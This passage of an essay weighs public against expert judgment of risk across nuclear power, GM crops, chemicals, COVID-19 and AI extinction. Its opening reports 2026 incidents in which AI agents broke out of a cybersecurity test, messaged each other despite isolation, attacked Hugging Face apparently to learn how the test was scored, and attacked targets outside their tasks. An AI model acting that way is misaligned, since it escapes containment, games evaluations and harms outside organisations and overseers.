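In February 2023, when chatbots had done little worse than insult people, Aaronson compared AI to an alien that "hasn't drawn a weapon yet" and advised people to hold their fire until they learned more. They have since learned more from an attack between 11 and 13 July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI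 systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

Other incidents followed a similar pattern. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models got into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was 6.3 percent.

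These incidents are good evidence for part of what the specialists predicted. AI systems pursued a goal by means their makers didn't want, cooperated without permission and got past barriers meant to contain them. These dangers are no longer "purely theoretical and fictional", which is how The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* described superintelligent AI in 2023.

These incidents are weaker evidence about hidden failures. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The delay reflects poorly on OpenAI's monitoring, though the agents did get caught, as Barak would have expected. But a list of known incidents can't show how many others went unnoticed.

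The incidents are also weak evidence about extinction. The agents weren't trying to hurt anyone, and breaking into a company is far short of killing everyone on Earth. How much the incidents should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely they were in a world where AI eventually causes extinction than in one where it doesn't.

A 5 percent chance of extinction, the median AI researcher's estimate, is odds of 1 to 19. If such incidents are twice as likely in a world that ends in extinction as in one that doesn't, the odds become 2 to 19, or about 9.5 percent. If they are a tenth more likely, the estimate rises to about 5.5 percent. The smaller change seems easier to defend, because people on both sides of the debate would expect such incidents. Yudkowsky would expect weak systems to fail visibly before a strong one failed fatally, and someone who thinks AI is an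 ordinary technology would expect careless companies to have accidents and then fix the causes.

Whether the fixes keep working would distinguish the two views. The British test is useful because researchers can repeat it on each new model. If the rate of unrequested attacks kept rising despite serious efforts to reduce it, there would be reason for more alarm, while a steady fall would be reassuring if the models couldn't tell they were being tested. Two models are far too few to establish a trend. But the incidents can justify better containment and monitoring even while the probability of extinction remains unsettled, because breaking into companies is harmful enough in itself.

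### Whether fear of AI could go too far

Someone who applies the same standard in both directions should be able to imagine the public fearing AI too much. In November 2023, Bostrom told UnHerd he had begun to worry that the growing attention to AI's dangers might "overshoot" and lead to a "permafrost", in which AI became so stigmatised that nobody ever developed it. He considered this unlikely, though less so than a year earlier, and said that never developing advanced AI would be a tragedy.

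The Daily Beast was wrong to describe this as an about-face, because in the same interview Bostrom said that people should be slightly more concerned about AI than they were. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* notes that he spent about the first four-fifths of the conversation on existential risk. He wanted concern to rise to the right level and then stop rising, which is hard to achieve with public opinion.

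Another reason Bostrom wants AI eventually is that he expects new biotechnology and nanotechnology to threaten human survival too, and thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could protect people from both. Suppose each of the three technologies has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. If AI comes last, people have to survive all three dangers, and their chance of doing so is 0.9³, or 73 percent. If AI comes first and removes the other two dangers, the chance is 90 percent. But Bostrom accepts that people need time to prepare, and the advantage disappears if rushing makes AI much more dangerous. If it raised AI's own risk from 10 percent to 30 percent, the chance of survival would be only 70 percent.

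There was little sign of a lasting ban on AI by autumn 2026, when very few Americans wanted to stop it completely. But policy on a technology can change quickly after an accident, as it did in Germany after Fukushima. An AI accident that killed a few thousand people might lead to a lasting ban, even if it revealed very little about the chance of extinction.

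## Candidate rules tested against every case

Anyone who proposes a rule for overriding the public has to say which features of a case justify an override. The table compares six cases on five features that people often cite.

| Case | How people know the probability | How far experts agree | Experts' record | Whether people can reverse the worst case | What an override does to those who disagree |
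|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | About 20,000 reactor-years of operation | Mostly, except about low doses | Too optimistic about meltdowns, closer on deaths | Partly, over decades | Exposes neighbours to a risk they reject |
| Radon at home | Studies of lung cancer patients' homes | Widely now, less so in 1991 | Early warnings held up | A repair stops the exposure but can't undo a cancer | Charges them for tests and repairs |
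| Industrial chemicals | Animal tests and studies of exposed people | Often little, and views vary with employer | False reassurances about lead, asbestos and PFOA | Hardly, if the chemical doesn't break down | Exposes them through air and water |
| GM crops | Decades of eating them and about 900 publications | Widely, on foods now on sale | No detectable harm so far | People can stop eating a crop, but its genes may spread | Lets others grow food they object to |
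| COVID-19 in February 2020 | A few weeks of unreliable case counts | Little | Advice changed within weeks | Society recovers, but the dead don't | Restricts people who feel safe |
| Extinction from AI | Arguments, surveys and recent incidents | Very little, with median estimates from 0.38 to 3 percent or more | None on extinction | No | Restricts or charges people who see no need |

AI differs from nuclear power in every column, so someone who treats the two differently can always find a reason. It is harder to accept the same reason in other cases. For example, if nobody should act on a danger until researchers have counted deaths from it, then governments were right to wait before acting on COVID-19 in February 2020.

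In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2000) wrote that comparing risks is indispensable for exposing inconsistent policies, but that no generally agreed set of principles settles every case. Each rule below has consequences that some of its supporters will be unwilling to accept.

### Following the best estimate of costs and benefits

A government that follows this rule puts the best available estimate of the risk into the break-even formula, whether the public's estimate is higher or lower. It would keep working reactors open, pay for radon repairs, stop digging up the swamp in Breyer's example and let farmers grow Golden Rice. The rule is harder to apply to AI, because the result depends so much on whose estimate is best and on what a precaution would achieve.

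In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied ordinary cost-benefit analysis to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They took their main probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated the chance over a century at 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83 percent, which leaves a 17 percent chance of at least one in a century, or about 1.85 percent per decade. At that rate, an average American would have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

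They proposed a package that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new germs, and AI safety research. They expected it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on distant generations.

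The case for the package does depend on the estimate that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support this figure by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and by their estimate of the total risk it is, because the package would break even by removing about a thirtieth of that risk. But someone who thought the total risk was 0.05 percent per decade would reject the package even if it removed all of it.

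The AI work alone is much easier to justify, because they expect it to cost no more than about $10 billion. On their figures, it breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is a risk of about 0.05 percent per decade, and the work would have to remove only about 3 percent of that to break even.

The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, arrived at much larger sums for AI alone. His baseline case has these inputs:

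- There is a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone, and the danger comes once, in ten years' time.
- Avoiding one death is worth $10 million.
- Spending can remove at most half of the risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.

He found that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations with other inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. It was also zero when he lowered the risk in the baseline case to 0.1 percent.

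The baseline result is hard to reconcile with those inputs. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. Lowering someone's chance of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to include ten years of spending when calculating the effect on risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. If it included ten years in both, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend in the baseline case would be zero.

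Jones's more modest advice can still be justified despite this problem. He told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Over ten years that is about $9,000 per person, which is worth paying if it lowers the risk by 0.09 percentage points. If the risk is 1 percent, the spending would have to remove about a tenth of it, which seems possible. The spending would not be justified on the superforecasters' estimate, because they put the total risk for the decade below 0.09 percent.

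Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculated that even if the risk is about 1 percent, an estimate they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it. That figure is the value of eliminating the risk entirely, which nobody knows how to do. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises another objection, that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and doesn't examine its incentives.

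The same economics can favour building dangerous AI. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) calculates the chance of extinction that people should accept in return for very fast economic growth. People who value every doubling of income equally should accept 33 percent, but those who gain less from each further doubling should accept 2 percent or less. If AI also halved death rates, even the second group should accept about 25 percent. Someone who defends reactors with cost-benefit analysis can't reject the method here, though they can dispute the inputs.

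Discounting also means that someone who expects a 2 percent chance of extinction every year should value a benefit 50 years away at only 36 percent of its full worth (0.98⁵⁰), because there may be nobody left to enjoy it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) concludes that a greater danger of extinction therefore weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it.

### Taking precautions against any serious possible harm

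*Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two well-known versions of the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version. They called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and did not require the precautions to be cost-effective.

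Sunstein accepted the weak version as sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). That version adds little to the best-estimate rule, because someone who multiplies a harm by its probability isn't waiting for certainty anyway. He rejected the strong version in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), arguing that every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

This holds in every case. Under the strong version, a government can't run a reactor, because it might melt down, or close it, because people might then breathe more coal smoke. It can't permit Golden Rice, because the rice might have a hidden danger, or ban it, because children might go blind. It can't allow superhuman AI, because the AI might kill everyone, or prevent it, because the AI might cure fatal diseases. Even treating drinking water with a new chemical would be both required and forbidden.

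Sunstein thinks people find the principle useful only because they notice some of these risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than gains, and many wrongly assume that nature is benign. They also ignore the wider effects of regulation, a tendency he calls "system neglect".

*In Harm's Way*, America's critical review of Sunstein, offers an answer to this for GM crops. The reviewer argued that no GM seed then on sale improved yield, nutrition or drought tolerance, and that most existed to let farmers use more weedkiller. If a crop has no benefits, going without it creates no risk, so the principle does give clear advice. But this amounts to comparing costs with benefits, and the argument doesn't work for a crop that might prevent blindness.

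### Deferring only to experts with a checked record

Governments could instead override the public only when the relevant experts have made predictions that others have checked. The scientists who study GM food would qualify, since people have eaten it for decades without detectable harm. So would the epidemiologists who warned about radon. Nuclear engineers would qualify on deaths but not on how often reactors melt down, so a government would have to use the operating record for that. Kehoe and the other experts who vouched for leaded petrol in the 1920s had no checked predictions, so New York City could have kept its ban.

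Nobody has a record of predicting extinction. The nearest substitute is forecasters' record of predicting progress in AI, which is poor. Besides the missed forecasts about mathematics, Shulman and Thornley mention August 2021 forecasts for four AI benchmarks. By June 2022, the results on two of them were outside the forecasters' 90 percent confidence range.

Governments can still have reason to act on AI under this rule. If no experts qualify, the public's own estimate stands, and more than half of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI down would be good. The rule stops specialists from overriding a calm public and optimistic AI researchers from overriding a worried one.

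But experts can't build a record on a new technology until somebody uses it. If every government had deferred to fearful voters when GM crops were new, nobody would have grown them and the evidence of their safety wouldn't exist.

### Weighting an estimate by its reliability

A less drastic version of the checked-record rule gives untested experts some weight. Let *w* be the chance that their method is sound, *a* their estimate, and *b* the estimate one would use without them. The weighted estimate is

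*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

Suppose specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent, and that without their arguments the estimate would be 0.1 percent. If their method has a 20 percent chance of being sound, the weighted estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 2.08 percent. A safety law that breaks even at 2 percent would just pass. If the method has only a 10 percent chance of being sound, the estimate falls to 1.09 percent and the law fails.

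The same method applies when experts are reassuring. Suppose engineers put the yearly chance of a €200 billion accident at a group of ten reactors at 0.05 percent, and opponents put it at 5 percent. Closing the reactors would cost €3 billion a year, which is worth paying only if the yearly chance is above 1.5 percent. The reactors should therefore stay open only if the engineers' estimate deserves more than about 70 percent of the weight. An estimate based on 20,000 reactor-years of operation should get that much weight, but one based on a model of an accident nobody has seen might not.

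Weighting matters less as the possible harm grows. The next table is for a precaution that costs $1 trillion and halves the risk. It assumes that the specialists put the risk at 10 percent, that the risk is zero if they are wrong, and that preventing a death is worth $5 million.

| Lives at stake | Break-even probability | Weight the specialists need |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4% | 40% |
| 1 billion | 0.04% | 0.4% |
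| 8 billion (everyone alive) | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| 10 million billion (including future people) | 1 in 25 billion | 1 in 2.5 billion |

With 10 million lives at stake, the decision depends on how much one trusts the specialists. With everyone's life at stake, they need only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right, and most people who have listened to their arguments would probably grant them that. The last row uses a low estimate of the number of future people, which Cremer and Kemp (2024) quote in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk. With that estimate, even someone with no credibility could demand the trillion dollars.

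Cremer and Kemp compare this to *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promise is so large that the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

Opponents of any technology can use this trick. If a worldwide ban on GM crops cost $10 billion and removed all danger from them, the ban would break even if the crops had a 1 in 4 million chance of killing everyone. No experiment could show that the chance is lower than that. A supporter of Golden Rice could reply that one of the children it saves might grow up to prevent human extinction, and no experiment could rule that out either.

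Taleb and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, went further and treated permanent ruin as an infinite harm. Any chance of ruin above zero then outweighs every possible gain, and a one-in-a-trillion chance counts as much as certainty. As with Kelly betting, the calculation can't rank two options that both carry some chance of ruin.

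One defence is to ignore very small probabilities. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) develops a theory of rational choice in which nobody has to prefer a long shot to a sure benefit if the long shot's chance of success is below some threshold, probably no higher than one in a billion. That would let us ignore the wizard, but not someone who claims that GM crops have a one in a million chance of ending humanity.

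Requiring people to earn the weight given to their risk estimates is a better safeguard. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an estimate of extinction risk is informative only when its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and definition of the outcome are clear. Specialists could also make predictions that others can check within a year or two, such as how often new models will attack targets outside their task, and their estimates could count for less when those predictions are wrong. Weighting estimates this way is most useful when the stakes are moderate or the precaution is very expensive. When a precaution against extinction is cheap, almost any honest weighting leads to the same decision.

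### Taking special care with irreversible harm

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein kept part of the precautionary principle. He argued that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for the option of preventing it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes this as paying a premium to keep things as they are while new information comes in.

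Suppose a new technology would bring benefits of $10 billion a year but has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of irreversible net harm. Five years of research would show whether it would cause that harm. Waiting costs $50 billion in lost benefits and avoids an expected loss of $100 billion, so waiting is worthwhile. If people could undo the harm after noticing it, and would lose only $50 billion in the meantime, waiting would avoid an expected loss of only $5 billion. If the research could never settle the question, society would lose $50 billion in benefits and the government would then face the same decision.

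Opponents of GM crops and nuclear power can both appeal to this principle. A modified gene may spread to wild plants, and nobody can recall it. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, and a country that has learned how to make a bomb can't lose that knowledge at will. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, concedes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time moves only one way, so the principle needs a narrower definition to be useful.

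The argument for waiting was strongest when the technologies were new. In the 1990s it was reasonable to ask for small trials before farmers planted GM crops widely, and in the 1960s there was a similar case for building reactors slowly. The argument is much weaker now because people have already learned most of what waiting could have taught them about the existing crops and reactors. Protesters who destroy field trials, as some did in the Philippines, prevent the learning that waiting is meant to allow.

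Waiting can do irreversible harm too. A child who goes blind from lack of vitamin A doesn't recover, and when coal replaces a reactor, some of the greenhouse gas it emits stays in the air for centuries. Supporters of fast AI development can say the same about everyone who dies before AI produces a cure. Extinction is different because, as Wiener points out, nobody could learn from it.

This rule gives AI-risk specialists a good argument for a temporary pause if they say what they expect to learn from it. It doesn't support an indefinite halt well, because keeping an option open is worthwhile only if someone might use it. The specialists would also have to accept that a pause could end with regulators allowing more powerful AI.

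Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, also defends taking extra precautions against worst cases. One reason is that politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. Another is that regulators sometimes can't assign probabilities at all, which makes the break-even formula unusable. Both reasons apply to AI, but the second is easy to exploit, because someone who dislikes a low estimate of reactor risk can always say that the true probability is unknown.

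### Exposing nobody to a risk they reject

The last rule is about rights. Many people think it is worse to expose someone to a danger they have refused than to charge them for a precaution they didn't ask for. If a government makes people pay $100 a year for an AI safety programme and the danger turns out to be imaginary, a later government can end the programme and refund the money, but no government can compensate someone who died in an accident they had always feared.

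This asymmetry is a reason to override a complacent public more readily than a fearful one. Someone who accepts it could consistently support strict AI rules that most people think unnecessary and oppose building a reactor in a town that doesn't want it. Plenty of people hold both views, but the asymmetry doesn't help specialists who want to restrict AI and also override public fear of reactors.

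Taken literally, a rule that everyone exposed to a risk must consent to it would forbid almost everything. If a reactor has 1,000 neighbours and each is independently 99 percent likely to accept it, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 23,000. The rule would also forbid coal plants, aeroplanes and most factories. A majority vote is more practical, but it allows the majority to impose the risk on everyone else.

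The line between imposing a risk and charging for a precaution is also blurry, because precautions can do harm themselves. After Japan closed its reactors as a precaution, people paid more for electricity, and Neidell and colleagues estimated that the higher prices caused deaths. Pandemic restrictions can take months of school from children, who can't get them back. A ban on Golden Rice takes nothing from shoppers in rich countries but exposes children elsewhere to a risk their parents never agreed to. The asymmetry holds when a precaution costs only money that people can spare, as food labels or testing for AI models might.

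Cremer and Kemp apply a similar idea to existential risk. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field and assumes that the future should hold as many happy people as possible and that humans should develop into something better. Under the field's best-known definition, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology, though few people would agree. Cremer and Kemp consider it undemocratic for a small group, funded largely by billionaires and clustered around a few elite universities, to decide which risks everyone should take.

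They also warn about *response risk*, the danger that a precaution does more harm than it prevents. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers they later kept, and the threat of extinction would give them the best excuse to do so. They point out that fear of nuclear war gave the American president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. They also criticise a paper in which Bostrom discusses fitting everyone with cameras and microphones to stop anyone from building a weapon that could destroy civilisation. They would put proposals to citizens' assemblies and then seek the approval of a wider group of citizens.

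None of this justifies letting companies build AI as they please. Cremer and Kemp fault Ord for recommending research on safe AI over delaying or stopping the technology. They think the public is often more cautious than its government, and note that critics of public opinion on nuclear power and GM crops call it too cautious. Anyone who wants citizens to approve limits on AI because the public is cautious must also let them reject nuclear reactors.

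Shulman and Thornley reply to part of this criticism. They agree that a policy based on the value of all future generations would be democratically unacceptable, because it could demand enormous sacrifices for a tiny reduction in risk. They therefore want governments to spend only what cost-benefit analysis supports, based on what citizens are willing to pay for their own safety. They think people who care more about the distant future should try to persuade others. If Americans became willing to contribute $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation.

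This answers the complaint about values well, because the calculation uses the citizens' own values. It doesn't answer the complaint about beliefs, because the probabilities still come mostly from Ord and other specialists, and Cremer and Kemp doubt the survey of AI researchers that he relied on. The calculation is still paternalist in Salanié and Treich's terms. A citizens' assembly could help by hearing the specialists and their critics before giving its own estimate, though that estimate might still be wrong.

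### Which pairs of verdicts each rule permits

| Rule | Existing reactors and GM crops | Chemicals | AI | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the best estimate | Allow them | Spend less on most waste sites and more on radon | Fund cheap safety work, and let the estimate decide on costly limits | Accepting faster AI development if the estimated risk falls or the benefits rise |
| Guard against any serious possible harm | Allow or ban them | Allow or ban them | Allow or ban it | Having no guidance |
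| Defer only to experts with a checked record | Allow them | Act on radon, and distrust untested reassurances | Leave it to the public, which mostly wants to slow down | Giving up expert warnings about anything new |
| Take special care with irreversible harm | Allow them now, after caution at the start | Restrict those that hardly break down | Pause while research continues | Admitting that early opponents had a case, and ending the pause when research stops helping |
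| Expose nobody to a risk they reject | Let neighbours refuse reactors, and label or separate GM crops | Forbid pollution that people haven't accepted | Impose strict limits | Letting public fear stop reactors even if coal replaces them |

Several rules therefore permit allowing reactors while restricting AI, the combination that critics call a double standard. The specialists can justify it most directly by appealing to irreversible harm. Under the best-estimate rule, they also need a fairly high estimate of the risk or a restriction with fairly small drawbacks. Under the checked-record rule, the restriction has to come from the public rather than the specialists.

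People can't fairly switch rules from case to case to get the answer they want. Someone who defends reactors with death rates and then opposes AI because it might be catastrophic has used the best estimate for reactors and strong precaution for AI. An opponent of reactors could do the reverse. Switching is fair only if the condition for it is fixed in advance and applies to everybody. For example, everyone could use the irreversible-harm rule whenever there is credible evidence that the worst case would leave nobody able to recover. An opponent of nuclear power could use that rule too, but would need evidence that civilian reactors make nuclear war noticeably more likely.
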